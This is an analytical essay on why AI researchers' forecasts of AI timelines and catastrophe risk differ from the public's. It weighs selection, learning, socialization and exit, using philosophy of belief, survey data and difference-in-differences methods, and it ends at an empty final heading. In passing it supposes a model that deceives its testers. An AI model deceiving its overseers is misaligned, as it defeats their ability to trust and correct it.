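# Why AI researchers think differently about AI: separating who enters the field from what they learn and absorb there

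## Four explanations for a distinctive view

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) tend to see its future differently from the public, and they also disagree with one another. They disagree about timelines (how soon AI systems will match human ability at most tasks) and risk (how likely such systems are to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction). Here, an AI researcher is someone who publishes on or builds AI systems, whatever their view of the risks. An AI safety researcher is someone whose main work is to reduce harm from advanced AI, in a company, a university or a non-profit.

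Suppose a safety researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 25%, and an equally skilled computer scientist puts it at 1%. What would justify crediting either number to expertise? We can check a weather forecaster's past forecasts, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Even the outcome would settle little. A century without catastrophe has a probability of 99% on one view and 75% on the other, so it would favour the computer scientist by only about 1.3 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the safety researcher by 25 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

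The remaining question is how the safety researcher arrived at 25%. In odds, 25% is 1 to 3 and 1% is 1 to 99, which differ by a factor of 33. If she began at 1% and moved because of what she read, she must think that what she read was about 33 times more likely in a world headed for catastrophe than in a world that is not. One could ask her to show that evidence. If she already held 25% at nineteen, before reading any technical papers, her training did not produce the number, although she may have tested it during that training. The same questions apply to the computer scientist's 1%.

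### The four explanations, and period effects

Selection at entry is the part of a group's distinctive view that its members held before they joined. For example, a student applies for a job in AI safety because she fears advanced AI, while a classmate who finds that fear silly never applies.

Learning is a change of view caused by evidence or arguments that bear on whether the view is true. For example, an engineer raises her estimate of AI risk after running an experiment in which a model unexpectedly deceives its testers.

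Socialization is a change of view that is caused by colleagues, status or belonging and would have happened regardless of the evidence. For example, a new employee finds that everyone at lunch expects human-level AI within five years, and he starts to give the same estimate because a longer one makes him look out of touch.

Selective exit happens when some kinds of members leave a group more often than others, which changes the group's average view. If five safety researchers put the risk at 30% and five put it at 10%, and three of the less worried ones leave, the average rises from 20% to about 24% although nobody has changed their mind.

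A period effect differs from all four explanations because it changes opinion inside and outside the field at about the same time, as in the response to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If a researcher's estimate and her dentist sister's estimate both rose by five points that winter, being in the field explains none of the rise. Both sisters may have learned something, since ChatGPT was evidence about what AI could do, but an equal shift leaves the gap between researchers and everyone else unchanged. If the same event shifts researchers' opinions more than other people's, one of the four explanations must still account for the extra change.

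Learning and socialization are the hardest to tell apart, because most arguments reach people through colleagues. As defined here, the difference depends on whether a person would have changed her mind if the argument had been bad. Very few people can answer that about themselves, and a well-known example from philosophy shows why.

### Cohen at Oxford

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the opening chapter of *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, Cohen (2000) recalls a teacher telling him that Harvard's W. V. Quine far outmatched Oxford's A. J. Ayer. Cohen had no opinion on their merits, and he chose Oxford because moving from Montreal to Europe sounded more exciting than moving to Massachusetts.

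At Oxford, Cohen learned to ask of any claim whether it was analytic (true by the meanings of its words alone, like "all bachelors are unmarried") or synthetic (true for some more substantial reason). In his second year he read Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", which denies that there are any analytic truths. Cohen did not want Quine to be right, but he also did not want to believe something just because he wanted to. So he worked hard at the arguments, read other philosophers' replies and some work more sympathetic to Quine, and decided that Quine was wrong.

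He was troubled that philosophers of his generation who had trained at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, and he could not believe that this was an accident. He concluded that, in some sense, he believed in the distinction because he had studied at Oxford, and studying at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound. He does not quite say that he would have rejected it had he studied at Harvard, but his account implies it, and Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, reads him that way.

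Selection at entry explains almost none of Cohen's own view, since he arrived without one and had chosen the place on a whim. Learning and socialization could both explain it. He studied the arguments with care, but he also thought that personal presentation and personal relationships made the local reasons at each university more persuasive. He had no way of telling how much of his conviction came from each.

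The AI case is less clear than the Oxford one, because hardly anyone joins a safety team for reasons unrelated to its views, such as the city it is in. A person who reads about the dangers of AI, finds the case convincing and then looks for work on them has chosen the field because she already agreed with it.

Cohen thought the accidental origin of a belief is only sometimes a problem. Someone raised to believe that the earth is round would have believed it flat if he had grown up among flat-earthers, but this need not worry him, because he can point to overwhelming grounds for his belief. The problem arises when a believer can find no relevant difference between herself and her opponent except upbringing. Cohen's principle is that you lack good reason to believe a claim over its rival unless you can justifiably think your grounds are better than the other side's. He found this principle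 hard to fault, but it implies that a great many thoughtful people are irrational, which he was reluctant to accept, and he left the matter as a paradox.

### When the origin of a belief is a reason to doubt it

Vavova defines an irrelevant influence as one that has affected a belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true. We all have beliefs influenced in this way, so such influences cannot always undermine a belief, but they are not always harmless either. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that someone with good reasons for a belief may simply count a helpful upbringing as luck. Vavova replies that someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should surely start to doubt it, even though the hypnotist's methods have no bearing on Maine's geography.

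She describes an experiment to find the dividing line. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become sure that it works. The experimenters then write to say that the video contained subliminal cues for half of the subjects, which primed them to find the data compelling, and that they can't tell you which half you were in. You can't reply that pet therapy works and that you must therefore have been in the unprimed half, because that reply relies on the judgment now in question. The experimenters also know that priming exists, but nothing suggests that anyone primed them, so an error is merely possible for them rather than about 50% likely, as it now is for you.

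Vavova concludes from this that you should revise your confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good reason to think you are mistaken, provided that reason is independent of the belief and of the arguments for it. On her reading, Cohen's actual case probably meets this condition. Setting the distinction itself aside, he thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy. If there is a fact of the matter, one of them was producing students with a false belief, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. If Quine had been charismatic and Ayer dull, Cohen could have reasoned that Harvard's students were more at risk of following a guru, and he could have kept his view.

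White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, thinks the problem is less serious. As Vavova reports him, he holds that an irrelevant influence disturbs us only because it draws attention to disagreement, so Cohen should be bothered only by the fact that able people at Harvard think he is wrong. White also warns that we could trust almost nothing if we had to establish our own reliability on independent grounds before trusting a belief. Vavova replies that her principle requires less than that. It requires us to revise a belief when we have independent evidence of error, but not when we merely lack independent proof of reliability. She answers the point about disagreement by noting that a dictator might brainwash a whole population, leaving nobody to disagree, and the beliefs would be no more trustworthy. This seems right, and it matters for AI because a research group in which everyone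 agrees can still owe its agreement to pressure.

Elga's *Lucky to be rational* (2008) replaces Cohen's whim with a coin toss and considers two versions of the story. In the first, both universities teach the same standards of reasoning, and students at each break them by trusting the local experts too much. Elga compares such a student to a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen can impair her judgment without her noticing, so a pilot who learns that she is at risk should trust her fuel calculation less, even if she got it right. In the second version, the universities teach different standards and the students apply them perfectly. Elga argues that the coin toss then gives the student no special reason for doubt and only reminds him of the general sceptical worry that a coherent set of beliefs might still be unjustified.

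Both versions have counterparts in AI. A safety researcher who accepts an argument from an admired colleague that she would reject from a stranger is in the pilot's position, and so is a computer scientist who laughs at the idea of catastrophe because his department does. The other version fits a dispute over what counts as evidence, in which one researcher gives weight to reasoning about systems that do not exist yet and another wants experiments on existing systems. Elga would let both keep their views. Vavova would be more critical if neither could give independent grounds for thinking her own training was better. But the two philosophers agree about the pilot, and data about researchers could help most with that case. Evidence that colleagues' approval changes people's estimates would be the kind of independent evidence of error that Vavova requires.

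The debate is still open. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that information about a belief's origin can alone reduce its justification. Boot, in a reply to Cohen that is also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, argues that Cohen confused what first caused a belief with what sustains it now. On this view, it hardly matters that a researcher first worried about AI because of a film if she has since found good arguments. The distinction is useful, but it does not resolve Cohen's case, because he had reflected on the arguments and suspected that Oxford had shaped that reflection too. Boot himself grants that upbringing influences how people reflect. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", probably including those of many AI researchers, in which discovering a belief's origin is no ground for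 giving it up but is a reason to look into the matter further.

Outsiders have an easier problem than researchers do. Schoenfield, in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, points out that ordinary probability theory copes well with doubts about a thermometer or a friend's testimony, and runs into trouble when people try to treat their own reasoning in the same way. A member of the public who wonders what to make of researchers' opinions can treat the researchers as an instrument. Let p be her probability, before hearing from them, that the danger is serious, and let r be the chance that the researchers' verdict is correct, whichever way the truth lies. If they report that the danger is serious, her new probability is

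p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)).

If p is 10% and r is 80%, the report raises her probability to about 31%. If r is 50%, which is no better than chance, her probability stays at 10%. The balance between learning and socialization in researchers' opinion matters to her because it affects r.

### Selection is not proof of error, and learning is not proof of truth

Selection at entry is defined by when people came to hold a view, regardless of how they came to hold it, so a view they brought with them can still be based on evidence. Nearly everyone who enters astronomy already believes that the earth goes round the sun, which is selection at entry in its purest form but no reason to doubt the belief. Similarly, a student may have noticed early that neural networks kept improving as they grew, concluded that powerful AI was coming, and entered the field for that reason. A survey researcher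 would rightly class her view as one she brought with her, even though she had evidence for it.

Selection does make agreement within a field weaker evidence. If five hundred people join a field because the same book persuaded them, an outsider can learn little more from their later unanimity than that the book is persuasive. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if they had arrived undecided and reached the same conclusion separately.

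Learning can also mislead people who assess arguments honestly, if the set they encounter is lopsided. If there are twenty arguments about AI risk, ten on each side, and each should shift the odds by a factor of 1.5, someone who starts at 1% and weighs all twenty ends at 1%. Someone who starts at 1% but encounters only eight of the worrying arguments and two of the reassuring ones ends at about 10%, even though she judged each one correctly. Her mistake, if she made one, was not accounting for how those ten arguments were selected.

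Cohen considered a defence like this, which he called the depth solution. It suggests that each community may make a more sophisticated case for its own view than outsiders ever hear. He thought this explained how intelligent people come to disagree but gave none of them a reason to stand firm, since each can be fairly sure that the other side has an equally deep case. A blog post on Cohen's example, *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), likewise concludes that if the two sides' reasons are equally weighty and each is merely more familiar with its own, anyone who realises this should lose confidence at once. A safety researcher who has read a hundred papers on deceptive models and a computer scientist who has spent as long watching models fail at dull tasks should each want to know what the other has learned.

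### Two populations

AI researchers and AI safety researchers enter their fields for different reasons, so selection may push their views in different directions, though it may push both groups toward shorter timelines. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are hopeful about AI progress are more likely to enter the field, and safety work seems most urgent to those who think powerful AI is near. On risk, selection probably drives the two groups' views apart. Few people choose to build a technology they expect to end in disaster, though some join AI companies hoping to steer them. People who think the danger is negligible have little reason to spend a career preventing it. Selection alone could therefore produce a gap between 1% and 25% by lowering one group's risk estimates and raising the other's, and the gap would not show which group was further from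 the truth.

The groups also overlap, and people move between them. Someone who trains models on a company's safety team fits both definitions. Suppose that AI researchers on average put the risk at 5% and safety researchers at 25%, and that an AI researcher who has raised her estimate to 15% moves to a safety team. Her move lowers the average in both groups, even though the only person who changed her mind became more worried.

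## Measuring how far researchers' views differ

To work out how much of a difference of opinion comes from each of selection, learning, socialization and exit, we first need to know how large the difference is. That depends heavily on which groups are compared. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments and are usually not AI specialists. It was 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among 15 specialists in threats to humanity's survival.

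The AI experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' and one and a half times that of the nuclear and biological experts. It isn't clear that the AI experts were more worried about AI than the nuclear and biological experts were, because the latter group's margin of error (1% to 4%) falls within the AI experts' (0.5% to 10%).

Most polls compare researchers with the public, which is easy to reach but differs from researchers in many ways besides working on AI, such as schooling, income and a taste for technical problems. Scientists in other fields are a closer match. People who took computing degrees and then chose other work are closer still, since they had similar training and could have entered the field. Suppose 30% of the public, 50% of these graduates and 60% of AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2040. Then 20 of the 30 points between researchers and the public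 also separate the graduates from the public, and only the remaining 10 need an explanation specific to the AI field.

### Anthropic's staff and American adults

The largest recent comparison comes from the AI company Anthropic. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of the company's employees and 10,980 US adults (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). They chose the employees because these people build and use advanced AI every day. Among other questions, they asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for that. The tasks ranged from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

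The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do, but disagreed about the future and about how much time AI saves them now.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own working time they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% (those with jobs) |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | over half | 5% (those with jobs) |
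| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median respondent's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The growth figures come from running each respondent's answers through Anthropic's economic model, so they are not the respondents' own forecasts. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to the gap between the two results.

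Park's (2026) Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, describes how the polls worked. The polling company Morning Consult recruited the adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population by age, sex, race, education, region and income. Half of them answered about 2027 and half about 2030. Anthropic polled its own staff in all departments, asked them only about 2030 and did not weight the answers. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. A five-point change in a month suggests that such figures are imprecise, but the change is small compared with the 52-point gap.

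The poll covered all departments, so its respondents include people in sales and other non-technical jobs, and many are not AI researchers as defined here. They also all work for one company, whose business depends on rapid progress in AI.

Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues infer that the groups have similar theories of the labour market but different experience of what AI can do. The inference about theories seems right, but the one about experience does not follow, because hiring people who already expected more of AI could produce the same pattern.

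To see why, imagine a chart of the public's answers, with the share of their own work that people expect AI to do along the bottom and the unemployment they expect up the side. The points slope upwards. Now suppose a company hires only from the right-hand end of the chart, because only people who expect a lot from AI apply. On their first day, before the job has taught them anything, its staff will have much higher expectations than the public but will still lie along the same sloping line. We should therefore see an equally strong link in both groups whether experience raised the staff's expectations or the company attracted people whose expectations were already high.

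The answers about time saved are better evidence that experience matters, because they concern people's present work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Few Americans have jobs like this. Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase did not come just from hiring more productive people. Sacher and colleagues polled the staff only once, so they cannot show whether the same employees' expectations changed over time.

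When the poll took place, the work at Anthropic was changing, and the company was also changing whom it hired. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior technical jobs made up a shrinking share of its hiring, and that hiring managers increasingly valued autonomy and judgment over technical expertise.

Many of those people were also new. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports a November 2026 estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median employee had been at Anthropic for about nine months. If that is roughly right, half the staff had less than a year to learn or absorb anything there, which makes it harder to attribute a 52-point gap to working at the company. Experience elsewhere could still explain the gap, since many new employees may have used the same tools in their previous jobs.

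Sorting the staff's answers by length of service would help, though perhaps less than one would hope. If 90% of people in their first week at Anthropic already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, experience there could explain little of the staff's belief. But if 70% of newcomers and 95% of five-year veterans expected it, the veterans might have changed their minds, doubters hired alongside them might have left, or the company might have attracted stronger believers when it was small and obscure.

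### AI experts and the public in Pew's survey

Pew Research Center (2025) compared 1,013 people who work in AI with a nationally representative sample of 5,410 US adults. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. eMarketer reports that 69% of experts and 21% of adults thought AI would help the economy. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's director of science and society research about this work in September 2025, describes the gap between the public and AI insiders as "night and day". He says the public fears that AI will erode basic human abilities and that nobody can really control it.

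On some questions, experts and the public gave nearly the same answers. Among experts, 55% had little or no confidence that US companies would build and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of adults. In each group, 55% were worried about bias in AI systems, and only about one in ten expected AI to be good for elections. This counts against the idea that the experts were simply loyal to their industry, since loyal people would presumably have trusted its companies more. A researcher trying to explain why experts differ from the public could also find a gap of 48 points or 4 points in the same survey, depending on the question.

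Some gaps also come from respondents' circumstances rather than from different opinions about AI, and none of the four explanations is needed for those. Pew found that 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, while 15% expected harm. People who earn their living from AI have an obvious reason to expect a benefit, but an illustrator with the same views about AI might reasonably expect harm.

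### What AI researchers said in 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers has no comparison group from the general public, but it covers both timelines and extreme risks in more detail. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues, several of them at the research group AI Impacts, emailed people who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues. They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses. To keep the survey short, they gave each person a random selection of the questions, so most results come from fewer than 2,778 people.

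The main timeline question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers asked 1,714 people for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey.

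Respondents then assumed that such machines would exist one day and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome.

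These answers can be consistent with Pew's. A researcher can expect AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years and also think there is a one-in-ten chance that it eventually destroys humanity. She would count as an optimist on Pew's question but as worried on a question about extinction. A general measure of optimism is therefore a poor substitute for a question about catastrophic risk.

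In the same survey, Grace and colleagues described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI system will give you exactly what you ask for rather than what you want. Over half the respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on Russell's problem today than on other problems in AI. Many AI researchers may agree with safety researchers that the danger is real but disagree about whether it is worth working on now.

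### Differences among the researchers

The largest difference within the survey was geographical. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than the rest. Their median answer on questions about extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in North America or Europe. Researchers may have brought this difference into the field, since people usually finish a first degree before they become researchers. But socialization could also have produced or maintained it, because people who studied in Asia are more likely to work there, among colleagues who studied there too.

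Where people worked mattered less. Researchers in companies and in universities gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. Years in the field and number of citations had no significant effect on timelines. Respondents with more experience were slightly less worried about risk. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 54% of those with five or more years in their current field, 51% of those with ten or more and 48% of those with twenty or more. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference, which is fair given how small the decline is. Even if the decline were larger, its cause would be unclear. Long experience might reassure people, worried people might leave, or people who entered in 2003 might have been less worried to begin with.

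Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median probability of extinction of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. This could be because thinking about AI risk makes people worry about it or, as Grace and colleagues warn, because worried people have more reason to think about it.

All of these figures are three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, so AI researchers would probably give earlier dates today as well. Comparing the 2047 date with the 91% of Anthropic staff who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 doesn't show how far AI researchers and AI companies disagree, because the two groups answered different questions three years apart.

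### How wording creates and hides differences

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording within their own survey. They asked a random half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. They asked the other half how likely it was to exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point came out 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Because the split was random, the two halves must have held much the same views.

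Because of this effect, comparing answers to different wordings can create a false difference between groups or hide a real one. If one team asked safety researchers for years and another asked AI researchers for probabilities, the safety researchers could appear to expect human-level AI 17 years sooner even if the two groups agreed completely. Suppose instead that safety researchers' estimates really are half those of AI researchers under either wording. If safety researchers are asked for probabilities, which doubles their estimate, and AI researchers are asked for years, both groups' estimates will be 17 years.

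Small changes in the definition can matter even more. Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked another group the same about every *occupation*. The forecast date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so it is hard to see how machines could master all tasks 69 years before they master all occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. The occupation question came after a series of questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and lacked an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

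Wording may also affect the public more than it affects researchers, which would change the measured gap between them even when both groups read the same text. Grace and colleagues cite another result from Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates about the chance of an AI catastrophe in different ways. The graduates' estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they first saw examples of the odds of rare events. Grace and colleagues suggest that such examples may move AI researchers less, because researchers are more used to probabilities. If so, adding examples to a questionnaire would lower the public's answers much more than the researchers', and the researchers would seem to have become more alarmed than everyone else.

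### Who does not answer

In the Anthropic comparison, the adults could choose "don't know" and the staff could not, although the staff could skip a question. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the adults chose "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues left them out of the percentages. If 21% chose it on the question about a Nobel-level discovery, the 39% who said yes are 39% of the 79% who gave an opinion, or about 31% of everyone asked. If the undecided had been forced to choose and had all said yes, the figure would have been 52%. Both figures are far below the staff's 91%, so the "don't know" option cannot explain this gap, though it could easily create or hide a gap of ten points.

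People who ignore a survey are a more serious problem, because nobody knows what they think. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and 38% of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If researchers with this concern were twice as likely to respond as the others, their true share of everyone contacted would be about 23%. If they were half as likely to respond, it would be about 55%.

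To prevent this, Grace and colleagues described the subject in their invitation only as the future of AI progress, although the invitation also linked to their earlier surveys, so people who followed the link might have guessed the topic. They also compared 369 people who responded with 589 who did not, using public information about sex, region, career stage, citations and workplace. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

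Imbalances like these distort the results only if the missing groups hold different views. Industry and university researchers had the same median estimate for extinction, and highly cited researchers answered much like everyone else, so neither imbalance should matter much. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people already preoccupied with the subject probably did not dominate the sample. Grace and colleagues found no sign of strong bias.

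That is reassuring, but these checks cannot detect the kind of bias in the worked example. If two professors have the same age and number of citations, the worried one may still answer the survey email while the other deletes it. Offering payment is one way to look for this bias, because money brings in people who would not have answered out of interest. In an initial pilot, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one group and nothing to another, and the group offered money had a substantially higher response rate. If a similar experiment found that the paid and unpaid groups gave the same answers about risk, that would be better evidence against bias than any match on age or citations.

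## Splitting the difference into entry, exit and later change

Even a survey with perfect wording and no missing answers would only give the size of today's gap between researchers and other people. To divide the gap among the possible explanations, we also need to know what both groups believed before the researchers joined the field. If we have those earlier views, the gap splits into three parts:

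today's gap = (entrants' earlier view − non-entrants' earlier view) + (stayers' earlier view − all entrants' earlier view) + (stayers' change − non-entrants' change)

Entrants are all the people who joined the field, including those who later left. Stayers are the entrants who are still in it, and non-entrants never joined. A group's view is its average answer to some question, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe. If we write N, E and S for the views of non-entrants, entrants and stayers, with 0 for the earlier date and 1 for today, the same equation is

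S₁ − N₁ = (E₀ − N₀) + (S₀ − E₀) + [(S₁ − S₀) − (N₁ − N₀)].

The earlier views on the right cancel out, so the equation is true for any numbers at all.

In an invented example, people who never entered the field raised their average estimate of the risk from 5% to 9% over ten years. Those who entered began at an average of 14%. The 60% of them who stayed began at 16% and are now at 26%, while the 40% who left began at 11%. A survey today would find a gap of 17 points between researchers, at 26%, and people who never entered, at 9%.

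Entry accounts for 9 of those points, because entrants began at 14% and non-entrants at 5%. Exit accounts for 2, because the people who stayed began 2 points above the average entrant. Later change accounts for the remaining 6, because the stayers' estimate rose by 10 points while the non-entrants' rose by 4. Someone who looked only at the stayers would attribute all 10 points to the field, even though the estimate also rose by 4 points among people who never entered it.

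The exit term covers people who left with unusual starting views, but it misses people who left because they had changed their minds. Suppose we trace the leavers and find that they are now at 12%. All entrants would then average 20.4% today, 6.4 points more than when they joined. If we compare stayers with all entrants on today's views, exit accounts for 5.6 points and later change for only 2.4. Both calculations are correct, but the first describes change among people who stayed and the second describes change among everyone who joined. Researchers who lose touch with the leavers can only do the calculation for stayers, and they may mistake the departure of people who stopped worrying for growing worry among those who remained.

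### When later change is an effect of the field

We can't tell from the split what caused the stayers' extra 6 points. To attribute them to being in the field, we have to assume that if the stayers had taken other jobs, their estimate would have risen by the same 4 points as everyone else's. It would then be 20% instead of 26%, and being in the field would account for the 6-point difference.

Economists call the last term a difference-in-differences (the change in one group minus the change in a comparison group), and they call the assumption parallel trends. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, explain that the two groups may start at different levels, so it is not a problem that the stayers began at 16% and the non-entrants at 5%. The calculation is wrong if the people who joined were already changing differently from those who didn't.

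Parallel trends is a demanding assumption when people choose their own field. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, prove that we can rely on it only if how much people's views would have changed if they hadn't joined is unrelated, on average, to why they joined. If we assume nothing about why people join, everyone's views would have to change by exactly the same amount outside the field, which is hardly ever true of opinions.

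Research on job training shows how the assumption can fail. In *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices*, Marx, Tamer and Tang (2022) cite Ashenfelter's 1978 finding that people who entered training programmes had typically seen their earnings fall in the year before. Some of them would presumably have recovered without any training, and a simple comparison would count that recovery as an effect of the programme. Similarly, a student might apply for an AI safety job just after reading a frightening book, when her estimate is unusually high. If she would have calmed down in any other job, the last term understates the field's effect on her.

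A formula from Ghanem and colleagues roughly estimates the size of this error. In its simplest form, it multiplies the initial difference between the groups by the rate at which that difference would shrink or grow outside the field. The stayers in the example began 11 points above the non-entrants. If a fifth of that difference would have faded anyway, the stayers' estimate would have risen by 1.8 points outside the field, and the field's effect is 8.2 points instead of 6. If the difference would have grown by a fifth, the effect is 3.8 points.

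So the further apart the groups are at the start, the more the answer depends on a guess about what would have happened anyway. Ghanem and colleagues checked this on the NSW job-training programmes in the United States, where an experiment had already measured the true effect. The difference-in-differences estimate was badly wrong when they compared participants with a very different group, but improved when they adjusted for people's characteristics. This is another reason to compare AI researchers with people who have similar training and, preferably, had similar opinions at the start.

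Even if parallel trends holds, the 6 points combine learning and socialization, because people in the field get both more evidence and different colleagues. They could be all learning, 2 points of learning plus 4 of pressure to agree, or 9 points of learning less 3 from colleagues who find such worries embarrassing. The numbers in the equation would be the same in each case. Marx and colleagues mention a similar result by Fudenberg and Levine, who analysed a model of people deciding how much effort to make. In that model too, a difference-in-differences gives the sum of a learning effect and a preference effect but cannot separate them.

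### Percentage points or odds

The example so far has counted change in percentage points, but we could also count it in odds, since evidence normally changes a belief by multiplying its odds. The non-entrants' rise from 5% to 9% multiplies their odds by about 1.88. The stayers' rise from 16% to 26% multiplies theirs by slightly less, about 1.84. Taking the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, turns this multiplication into addition, so we can use log-odds in the same equation.

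| | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 9 | 1.13 |
| Exit | 2 | 0.16 |
| Later change | 6 | −0.02 |
| Today's gap | 17 | 1.27 |

Later change accounts for about a third of the gap in percentage points but none of it in log-odds, even though both columns are based on the same opinions.

There is a good argument for using log-odds when the same news reaches everyone. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide to probability, explains that a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to a person's log-odds wherever she starts. Suppose everyone hears about a new AI system and thinks the news is 1.88 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone at 5% should move to 9%, and someone at 16% to 26%. The stayers' extra 6 points could therefore be entirely a period effect, with no contribution from the field.

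But not every change of view works like this. A newcomer who wants to fit in might move halfway from her own percentage to her colleagues', which would give us no reason to prefer log-odds. The right scale depends on why people changed their minds, which is what we were trying to find out.

This problem extends beyond the example. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that parallel trends can hold on every scale in essentially three situations. Either who joined was effectively random, or the distribution of views in each group would have stayed the same over time, or the population is a mixture of people of these two kinds. None of these describes AI researchers well, since they chose their field while opinion about AI was changing quickly.

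Data can sometimes reveal the problem. Suppose the share of non-entrants who put the risk below 1% fell by 30 percentage points, but only 10% of the stayers had ever given that answer. If the stayers had followed the same trend, −20% of them would now give it, which is impossible, so parallel trends cannot hold on every scale. Roth and Sant'Anna found similar negative shares in US wage data for 2007 to 2015, when they used states that had not raised their minimum wage to predict what would have happened without an increase in states that had. The negative shares disappeared when they started from 2010, but they warn that passing this test does not prove that the choice of scale is harmless.

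The table also treats everyone in a group as if they held the group's average view. A real study should convert each person's answer to log-odds before averaging. This can make a large difference, since answers of 1% and 27% average 14% in percentages but only about 6% in log-odds. An answer of 0% has no log-odds, so the analyst has to replace it with some small number, and the result may depend on the choice. I would trust a conclusion about later change more if it held in both percentages and log-odds.

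### What people learn before they join

People often read the arguments about AI risk before they apply for a job in the field. If reading raises a student's estimate of the risk from 5% to 14% before she joins a safety team, the 9-point increase is counted in the entry term, even though it came from learning.

Roth and colleagues describe a related assumption, which studies of this kind often leave unstated, that a treatment has no effect before it begins. Joining a field can easily violate this assumption. Someone who accepts a job in June and starts in September may spend the summer reading her new team's papers and getting to know its members. If she takes a survey on her first day, her "earlier" view already includes part of the field's influence. This makes the entry term too large and the later-change term too small by the same amount.

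An earlier starting date can change all three figures. Suppose we had also questioned everyone in the invented example at age sixteen, and found that future entrants were at 6%, whether or not they would later leave, and non-entrants were already at 5%. With sixteen as the starting date, entry accounts for 1 point of today's gap, exit for none and later change for 16, compared with 9, 2 and 6 when we started from the first day at work.

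Both survey dates have drawbacks. A survey at sixteen comes before nearly all of the reading, but the later-change term then includes everything that happened at university and in other jobs, much of which has nothing to do with the field. A survey on the first day excludes those years, but it doesn't show how people formed the views they arrived with. A study that used both dates could show that the future entrants gained 8 points between sixteen and joining, and then investigate why. Some of that gain may have come from learning, such as reading a book alone, and some from socialization before entry, such as joining a student club where everyone was already worried.

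### People who are easier to move

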